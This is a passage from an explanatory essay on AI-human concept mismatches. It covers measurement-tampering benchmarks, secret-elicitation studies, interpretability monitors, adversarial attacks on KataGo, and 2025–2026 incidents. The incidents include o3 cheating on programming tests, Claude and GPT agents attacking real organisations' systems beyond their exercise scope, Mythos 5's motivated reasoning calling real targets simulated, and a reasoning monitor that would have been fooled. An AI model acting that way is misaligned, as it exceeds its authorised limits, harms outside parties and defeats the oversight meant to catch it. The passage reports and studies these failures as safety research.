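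Bob's mistakes may also have been easy to see through because the models had learned about sums and reviews before anyone trained them to answer Bob wrongly, so the correct knowledge was probably still there. The researchers mostly used a form of training that changes the network only slightly. When they retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69% in the models they compared. If a mismatch forms while a model is first learning a concept, there may be no correct version for a probe to find. In this respect, a quirky model is more like o3, which understood what the user wanted and did something else, than like a system with a different concept.

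### Diamonds in computer code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the story of the diamond and the cameras into short computer programs. In each program, the vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector take several actions, and then three measurements check how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other changes to the code make the vault report the right shine and print "Diamond", so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is safe.

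A language model learned to predict the measurements. The researchers then tried to use its internal activity to tell real successes from fake ones. They had written templates for the possible actions by hand, 29 for easy actions that could not produce a fake success and 76 for harder ones. The detection methods could rely on the measurements in programs made only from easy actions. In the other programs, some successes were fake, and the methods had to work without information about which ones.

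Three other collections covered the same problem. The first contained stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, and GPT-4 decided what the auditors would find and what was true. In the second, the task was to tell whether a text met a certain condition, but the only measurements were signs that other edits could also leave. In the third, the task was to tell whether a piece of code was correct or merely passed its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

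Four methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to the best achievable score. The best method beat the baselines on the stories and the edited texts but fell well short of that score. None of the methods made much progress on the code, partly because the language model was poor at predicting the code's test results to begin with. Roger and colleagues consider the diamond programs their least realistic collection and the code the closest to a problem that developers will soon face, so success on the code would have been the most informative.

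A probe trained on easy cases could also be misleading on hard ones. On the stories, probes trained only on the trustworthy examples scored significantly below 0.5, which means they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. The researchers could see this because they had the answers, but developers without them might have trusted the probe.

The method that did best on the stories learned from cases in which the measurements contradicted one another. If the vault's description includes "Diamond" but nothing inside is hard enough, tampering has probably falsified one measurement but not another. Kulveit expects to see clumsy failures of this kind before a dangerous one. The diamond collection had about 3,000 such contradictions in its 20,000 less trustworthy training programs. If an AI went straight from honest behaviour to flawless tampering, this method would have no examples to learn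 from.

These experiments made detection easier in other ways too. The tampering came from a fixed set of templates, so it followed recurring patterns. The language model only had to predict what the programs would do, a task that didn't reward hiding anything. The diamond programs also left no doubt about what counted as a diamond, so they tested only whether a tool could find a known fact.

### Secrets planted in newer models

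More recently, researchers have trained models to keep secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word did not appear in the prompt or in the training examples, so the model had to work it out from the hints it learned to give. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internal activity.

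In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. In every setting, the most effective techniques started the model's reply and let the model continue it, which sometimes led it to reveal the secret. These techniques do not require access to the model's internals.

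These results are encouraging for finding secrets that a model can put into words, though the auditors knew there was a secret to find. A model with a mistaken concept of consent would have no secret to reveal. Prompting it with the start of a confession would not expose the error, because the model had never represented it as an error.

*MechELK* (2026) first finds activity inside a model that seems to carry knowledge, then intervenes on that activity to rule out mere correlations, and finally strengthens it to bring the knowledge out. The paper reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Researchers can count such successes only if they have some way to recognise the right answer, so the figure cannot easily be extended to questions nobody can check.

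*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model to reveal what the first leaves out. The second personality can draw directly on the model's internal activity because it is part of the same network. This could expose deliberate concealment, but if both personalities use the same concepts, the second will probably make the same mistakes as the first.

### Translating internal activity into text

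Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a full explanation has proved difficult and that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

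Interpretability tools are becoming more necessary because what models write reveals less than it used to about how they reach their answers. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language than explaining whole networks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes in words a list of numbers recording the model's activity at one point. The second copy receives only the description and tries to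 reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they became more informative as training progressed. They revealed details such as a user's likely occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Models increasingly recognise tests, and the tool revealed cases in which Claude had recognised one without saying so. In another evaluation, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the agents with the tool did better than the baselines.

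Anthropic now runs monitors based on this kind of translation on its deployed models. Lindsey does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. They can give developers a reason to investigate, but finding nothing is not strong evidence that a model has no hidden problem.

Concept mismatches are particularly hard to detect with natural language autoencoders because both copies of the model share them. Suppose a model treats people as consenting whenever they do not object. When someone stays silent, the first copy might describe the model's activity as "the person consents", and the second copy could accurately reconstruct the activity from that description. The tool would score well, and a human reader would take "consents" in its usual sense and see nothing wrong. Developers would be more likely to notice the mismatch if they compared the description with the conversation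 and saw that the person had never agreed. They would need to think of checking such cases, and people would have to be able to judge them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main audit findings with independent methods, which helps catch descriptions that the tool made up. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Reify This*, arguing that interpretability researchers mistake abstractions and statistical artefacts for real things inside networks. Experiments that change activity inside a network and observe the effect partly answer this objection, since an artefact should not reliably control what a model does. But these experiments can show that some activity matters without showing that researchers have labelled it correctly.

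### Concepts with no human word

A tool that produces words may have trouble with a concept that no word expresses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing. The lens can reveal reasoning that never appears in the model's answer. But the paper also reports that a much larger amount of automatic processing happens alongside these concepts, just as people can report only a small part of what their brains do.

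An unfamiliar concept could be in that larger part, or it could appear as a misleading set of familiar words. For the hypothetical data-mining system that groups together some hospital patients, a flock of birds and a high-pressure system, the lens might show "hospital", "birds" and "weather" without showing what links them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly by filtering out spurious words. Filtering makes the results easier to read, but it might also remove odd word combinations that were the only trace of an unfamiliar concept.

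One response is to invent new words, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend. A new word helps only if people can learn what it covers, and they may learn this from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts. Researchers could collect cases that strongly activate an unexplained pattern inside a model and ask experts what the cases have in common. But outside chess, the experts would usually have no strong program to check their conclusions.

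Another response is to look for signs that a concept is missing before trying to name it. The score that Parisini and colleagues illustrated with a traveller on a round Earth is meant to do this. It compares a model restricted to a list of human concepts with patterns that an algorithm finds in a network without human labels. If two listed concepts usually rise and fall together, a pattern that strongly raises one should also raise the other. If it lowers the other instead, the list may be missing a concept that would explain the contradiction.

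Parisini and colleagues also tried the score on real data. Using 28,000 news headlines, they trained one model to detect sarcasm from only two concepts, positive and negative sentiment, which tend to move in opposite directions. They trained another with a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. The contradiction score was higher for the model without the third concept. For models that had to tell gulls from terns in photographs, the score was also higher without a concept for the pattern on the wings. Both differences were only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.0488, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

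In both tests, the researchers deliberately left out a concept that people already had a name for. The score can suggest that a list of concepts is incomplete, but people still have to work out what is missing. In the researchers' simulations, the score was higher when a hidden concept contradicted the relations among the known ones than when it fitted them or was unrelated to them. An AI could therefore rely heavily on a concept unrelated to any on the list, and this method might not warn developers.

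## Whether a mismatch stays corrected once it is found

After developers find a mismatch, their repair may fix every error they know about and still leave the concept wrong in other cases. In the earlier story about an AI that produces smiles, the programmers ruled out tickling, and the AI later gave people heroin instead. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, has gone through several repairs since 2022, and researchers have attacked the repaired versions to test whether the corrections held.

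### A shape that superhuman Go programs misjudge

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties is captured and comes off the board. Players therefore spend much of the game judging which groups are alive, meaning safe from capture.

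In almost all positions, KataGo agrees with good human players about which groups are alive. It goes wrong when a group connects to itself in a large loop, and may treat such a group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. Amateurs handle these positions easily.

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator David Wu, writing as lightvector, gave a simplified account of the likely cause. The network seems to have learned something like a walk along the group, starting at any stone and adding up liberties in every direction until the group ends. On a large loop the walk never reaches an end, so it keeps counting the same liberties. Suppose a looped group has six liberties and the enemy stones around it have ten. The side with fewer liberties usually loses a race to capture, so the loop is in trouble. But going round twice gives a count of twelve, which makes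 the loop look safe.

Wu estimated that this way of counting works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it fails in theory, the looped group is often alive anyway. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles loops. The image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them used a similarly useful shortcut.

In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu added that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake. Another shortcut may contribute. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. Players usually call an eye false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule fails for some loops, where two eyes that look false keep the group alive. This misleads people at first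 too, but they usually understand quickly once someone explains it.

### An opponent trained to find the flaw

KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should expose weaknesses that are easy to find, because one side can exploit the other's mistakes. But if both sides misjudge loops in the same way, neither is likely to build one.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

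The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass before it had removed a few stray enemy stones. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo used, those stones could prevent it from scoring a large area. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The opponent's method stopped working, and KataGo was about as strong as before.

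They trained another opponent against the repaired program, and in 2022 it discovered the loops. The opponent lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

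The opponent otherwise plays badly and loses even to amateurs. Its method also worked against other superhuman Go programs it had never played. Human experts learned the method from its games and used it to beat several of these programs consistently, without a computer's help. In another forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, gennan wrote that a 5-kyu player, roughly a mid-level amateur, also reported success.

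Wu had found a milder form of the flaw a couple of years earlier, when tests of two other Go programs showed that they had great trouble with looped groups. Human players knew the shape too, and called one version the "two-headed dragon". But loops seldom arise unless someone aims for them, so programs rarely lost games because of the flaw, and neither ordinary results nor further gains in strength showed how serious it was.

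### Repairs and new attacks

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the flaw. They hoped for a program that would not make game-losing blunders a person would avoid, and that no opponent trained with little compute could beat.

Wu began the first repair in December 2022 by having KataGo start 0.08% of its practice games from handwritten positions with loops. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The repair worked well against the known attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the researchers' games, reports that the May 2023 network beat the original opponent in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without looking ahead.

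But the opponent started winning again when researchers trained it further against the repaired networks. They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network, which they called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest loop attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, more oblong loop.

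For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo until it resisted the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it won again or reached its computing limit. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time.

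After the ninth round, the researchers trained a new attacker. It used less than 5% of the defender's computing power and again learned to win with loops. The loops differed across these attacks in size, position and the stones inside them. A person would find the differences slight and the positions no harder to defend, but a network that had learned to handle one kind of loop could still misjudge another.

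The third repair replaced the network's design. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might favour judging groups locally. Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against Go professionals, but it also misjudged loops, even on an 11-by-11 board. The original opponent won 2.5% of games against it without further training.

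The table shows how often attackers won. It includes one result from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI. Visits measure how much KataGo looks ahead before each move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

| Go program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | Original loop | 4,096 | 97% |
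| The same | Original loop | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained loop | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Retrained loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Retrained loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Loop from the fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
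| The same | Loop from the fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It does show that the repairs helped. The fresh attacker almost stopped winning when the defender searched eight times as much, whereas the original attack still won 72% of games against the unrepaired program at 10 million visits. But another attacker won 42% of games against the same defender at a much higher level of search. A person could also carry out several of the attacks by hand.

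A mixed design looked more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer parts in one network and trained it on a million games between strong human players. They then played it against the original opponent 30 times from each of 24 positions with loops. It lost 23.91% of the games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network with the same training. This is a large improvement, but the opponent had no chance to adapt to the new network, and KataGo's first repair had looked even better in that kind of test.

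### The flaw in 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the research problem was "still unsolved" because loops combine with too many other features. The groups in a race to capture may share liberties, have eyes of different sizes or depend on a fight elsewhere, and three or four groups may be involved at once. Training can cover most of these combinations, but the network may still misjudge an unusual one with a large enough loop.

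KataGo's release notes for *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and for the releases of the year before list no fix for looped groups, though they do announce experimental support for training transformers. Transformer networks for KataGo followed later in 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These networks may also handle loops better, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built had the flaw too, so good results in ordinary games would not show that the flaw is gone. To find out, someone would have to train new attackers against the new networks.

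A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possible situations. KataGo might almost have the human concept, with one or two bugs that more training could remove. Or it might have a huge number of small errors, so that a new attacker could always find another one. The commenter thought the first would not be so bad and the second would be very worrying. The attacks since then look more like the second, but the nine rounds of training covered only a small part of the possible attacks, so the first is still possible.

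The commenter also saw the flaw as evidence against Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. If many kinds of mind arrive at the same concepts, we might expect a program that plays Go better than any person to learn what counts as a living group. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that loops are so rare in KataGo's games that they barely affect what it needs to predict. That would explain the flaw, but it would also mean that two minds can agree on a concept only in cases where their experience has required it.

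### Image classifiers trained on human judgments

Researchers have had more success in bringing image classifiers closer to people. Fel and colleagues, who found that the most accurate classifiers were becoming less human-like, also developed a remedy, the neural harmonizer. It changes what a network tries to achieve during training:

total error = classification error + λ × difference between the network's map and the human map

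The researchers had used the same kind of maps to compare networks with people. λ sets how much the difference between the maps counts. The method compares the maps at several levels of blur, so the network can match the general area that people marked without matching every pixel. The method also includes a standard penalty on large weights. For pictures without a human map, the network learns only from the classification error.

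The researchers trained four networks in this way, and all four became more human-like without losing accuracy. One of them, a vision transformer, went from an agreement score of 28.7% to 72.6%. Its accuracy improved by 4%, and it relied far less on the surroundings of objects. Two other networks had similar gains in agreement and accuracy, while the fourth became much more human-like but hardly more accurate.

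Training rewarded the networks for matching human maps, so a higher agreement score is unsurprising. The timed test of spotting animals in partly hidden pictures gives stronger evidence. The harmonised networks' decisions in that test also became more like people's, although training had not rewarded this. The correction had affected how the networks used parts of a picture as well as which parts they used.

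In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) adjusted how similarity is read from the networks without changing the networks themselves. They used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people who saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. If the pictures show a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone chooses the candelabra. On other sets, people disagree often enough that even a perfect predictor could match only about 67% of their answers overall.

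A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, *x*. The researchers multiplied every list by the same table of weights, *W*, and calculated the similarity *S* of two pictures from the adjusted lists. The model's probability that people will consider pictures *a* and *b* the most similar pair among *a*, *b* and *c* is

exp(*S*_ab) / (exp(*S*_ab) + exp(*S*_ac) + exp(*S*_bc))

For example, if the cat and the dog have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, the probability is 7.39 / 9.39, or about 79%. The researchers chose *W* to make people's answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

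The adjustment improved agreement on pictures that weren't used to make it, and on two sets of judgments from other people doing a different task. In one set, 20 people arranged 118 pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. In the other, 20 people did the same with 144 pictures. The adjustment therefore captured something about how people group objects, beyond how they answer one kind of question.

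The adjustment did not remove the whole mismatch. Afterward, even the best networks, which had learned from very large collections of pictures, matched people's odd-one-out choices only 60–61.5% of the time. Animal and food concepts were easy to recover, but sports and royalty concepts were harder. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones, so the researchers doubt that scale alone will close the gap.

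The follow-up study *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) tested such a correction by comparing AligNet, a network adjusted towards human judgments, with UnaligNet, an unadjusted version of the same network. The researchers searched for pairs of pictures on which the two versions differed most. They kept 100 pairs that AligNet represented as much more similar than UnaligNet did, and 100 for which the reverse was true. When people rated the similarity of each pair, their ratings consistently matched AligNet better. In the three pairs that people rated least similar, UnaligNet had wrongly represented the pictures as very similar.

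### Ordinary tests and determined attackers

Researchers tested the repairs for pictures and for Go differently, so the apparent success of one and failure of the other can't be compared directly. The vision studies mainly measured agreement with people on ordinary photographs. By a similar measure, KataGo's repair succeeded too, since KataGo now gets most of the known looped positions right. If someone trained an opponent to find pictures that a harmonised network misjudges, it might well find some. The test of AligNet came closest to such a search because the researchers looked for extreme disagreements, but they chose from existing photographs and did not create pictures to fool it.

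An attacker can find errors that look unimportant in an ordinary test. Suppose a repair fixes some share of the many kinds of looped position. An attacker who tries 50 kinds at random, and needs only one that works, is more likely to find an unfixed kind than a tester who plays one at random.

| Share of kinds fixed | Chance that the tester finds an error | Chance that the attacker finds one |
|---|---|---|
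| 90% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% |

The tester would see a repair that fixes nine in ten kinds of mismatch as a major improvement, but it would make almost no difference to the attacker. The real attackers also learned from their failures instead of guessing at random, so they would do better than the table's figures. Typical-case and worst-case reasoning therefore lead to different verdicts on KataGo. The repairs make it a better partner for people studying Go, but they don't make it safe against someone trying to beat it.

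Whether an advanced AI faces such an attacker depends partly on how it makes decisions. A person might try to deceive it, but its own search for plans could also lead it to cases its concept gets wrong, just as KataGo's opponents found loops. A small remaining error would then matter much more than in an AI that only sorts the cases people give it.

Coverage also affected the results. The odd-one-out answers covered 1,854 kinds of object, and the human maps covered nearly 200,000 photographs. Both collections record human judgments on a broad range of cases, including many that the networks already got right. KataGo's extra training positions came mostly from loops that someone had already used or thought of. They provided little information about the next kind of loop, and the network did not learn the general idea from them as people do.

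The adjustment to similarity judgments had a further advantage. Its success suggests that the network already represented much of what people notice about objects, because multiplying by a table of weights can only stress or combine existing information. KataGo may have no such information about loops. If its network doesn't represent whether a group connects back to itself, reweighting can't supply that information, and training has to build a new concept. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has examined the network's internals to check it.

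The fix for the passing trick shows another way to make a repair last. The researchers could say exactly when KataGo should be allowed to pass, so they programmed a rule that applied in every position and did not depend on what the network had learned. A similar rule for loops would have to cover every way a loop can combine with other groups, and Wu thinks there are too many to list. Developers might be able to write firm rules for some AI actions, such as switching off a monitoring program, but this would be much harder for concepts like "harm" or "consent".

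In some respects, KataGo should have been easier to correct than an AI with a mistaken idea of consent. The rules of Go settle who won, the researchers could play as many games as their budget allowed, and a serious error soon led to the loss of a large group of stones. Even so, training on known mistakes did not remove the underlying flaw. For concepts without such clear results, developers would also have to notice each new error and agree that it was one.

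Developers can test a correction on cases that were not used to make it before they rely on it. If they test only the errors that prompted the correction, they cannot tell whether the system has corrected its concept or memorised exceptions. The harmonised networks passed a test on new cases when their decisions about animals improved. KataGo failed a harder test each time a newly trained attacker beat it.

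Tseng and colleagues still think that a fully robust Go program may be possible. Defending against any one attack takes little computing power, so training against a large and varied enough set of attacks might teach the program the general idea. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence during the nine rounds, so faster ways to find them would help the defenders. They also suggest training a program against many different opponents instead of copies of itself, or letting it keep learning while attackers adapt to it. That last approach suits a Go program, which can lose a game and learn from it, but an AI that controls something important may do serious damage before it learns from its mistakes.

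## How much warning and time the incidents of 2025 and 2026 gave

Language-model agents carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. They test the gradual view more realistically than Go programs do, because they can affect people outside the laboratory and are given their goals in ordinary language. If the view is right, mild failures should have come before serious ones, and developers should have noticed the mild failures and fixed them before much more capable models arrived.

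A mild failure came first. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tests even though it told METR that its plan went against what the user wanted. The cheating hurt nobody outside the tests. A year later, agents working on practice exercises broke into the computers of real organisations.

### Break-ins during practice exercises

Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves finding a secret piece of data on a practice network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which computers the model could attack. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, as is standard in such tests.

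When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so Anthropic thought they had attacked real targets believing these were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' statements alone.

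Claude Opus 4.7's case comes closest to a concept mismatch. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was permitted, because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise and the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. A person would ask whether the owner had agreed, so Opus 4.7 may have had a looser concept of "authorised" than people do. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that its concept was close to ours but that it applied it carelessly.

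An internal research model spent a long time testing the internet connection, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and attacked a target. When it later realised that the target was real, it stopped at once. In July, Anthropic had singled out this kind of stopping as the behaviour it most wanted to see. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as noting that the behaviour had occurred only in the most recent model, and as warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. The warning was justified, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed the run, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

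### Evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise

Anthropic is most worried by the case involving Claude Mythos 5. Over about 1,900 actions, the model made harmful software available for download, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes these systems all belonged to security companies that examine suspicious software. The model then entered one company's live database. Throughout, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

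To find out whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulation, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each action without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated only about 1% of them that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the remaining 27%. On a test of isolated cases, the model would therefore have shown a reasonably good concept of "real".

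Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, it did so in only about 15%, and later in almost none. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the answer as a private note, and 13% otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model explicitly knew its reasoning was misleading.

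Even when the model considered that its surroundings might be real, it rarely changed course. In one set of replays, Anthropic added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with a live computer on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

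A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going because of its own recent activity. More examples of real and simulated systems would do little to fix this, because the model could already tell the two apart.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

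The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. During a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. In this case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

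At first, the institute could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this by replaying the incident with altered information. When a task produces more text than a model can read at once, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Another program made up the results of the model's actions, so none of those actions reached anyone.

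The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, with about four statements added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. But when allowed to continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements. In 25 more replays with a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in three.

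Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

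Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for its view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. It sometimes treated the year 2026 on the system's clock as a sign of a simulation, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion should sometimes point the other way. Less capable Claude models gave fewer such reasons, so weak reasoning does not explain the pattern either. The researchers call it motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

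In the replays, Mythos 5 seems to have had much the same concept of "simulated" as people do. It applied the concept when someone asked a direct question, but often failed to act on it while pursuing a goal. o3 did the same in 2025, with far less at stake. One could still describe this as a concept mismatch. If the model counts whatever it needs to attack as "simulated", then the concept that guides its actions differs from the one in its answers. But this description is more complicated and fits the replays less well.

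The word "authorised" is harder to classify, because the institute had not told the models to avoid deceiving people outside the exercise. Cyber Daily reported that the institute had not previously seen a clear need to spell this out for models that developers had already trained to behave as people intend. A model could share the human concept in clear cases and still differ about how much an open-ended instruction permits. The replays in which the model said the attack was out of scope count against this explanation for Mythos 5, but not necessarily for Opus 4.7.

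### Warnings about the kind of failure but not its severity

Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials while working. Anthropic published both findings in its reports on those models and concludes that the break-ins were more severe cases of known problems. The gradual view predicts this progression from milder to more severe cases.

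Anthropic could not tell from the milder cases how bad the later ones would be. Its tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, because it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits. The UK institute said that its test design had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but that it too had not anticipated the extent and severity, The Record reported.

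According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July, during an evaluation. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 past runs. That search missed a fourth, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

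The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 in the meantime. Anyone who had read the transcript could have seen that breaking into a stranger's computer was wrong. This is an easier problem than the one that worries Christiano and colleagues, in which people cannot recognise a wrong answer even when they look at it. But somebody still has to read the transcript, and agents now produce far more text than people can read.

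Developers use AI monitors to read some of what AI agents produce, and these monitors can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews models' written reasoning after they have acted. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

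### Weaker models that stopped for practical reasons

Completed attacks can also give a late warning. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. Opus 4.8 did in 8% of runs, and the more capable Mythos 5 did in 60%.

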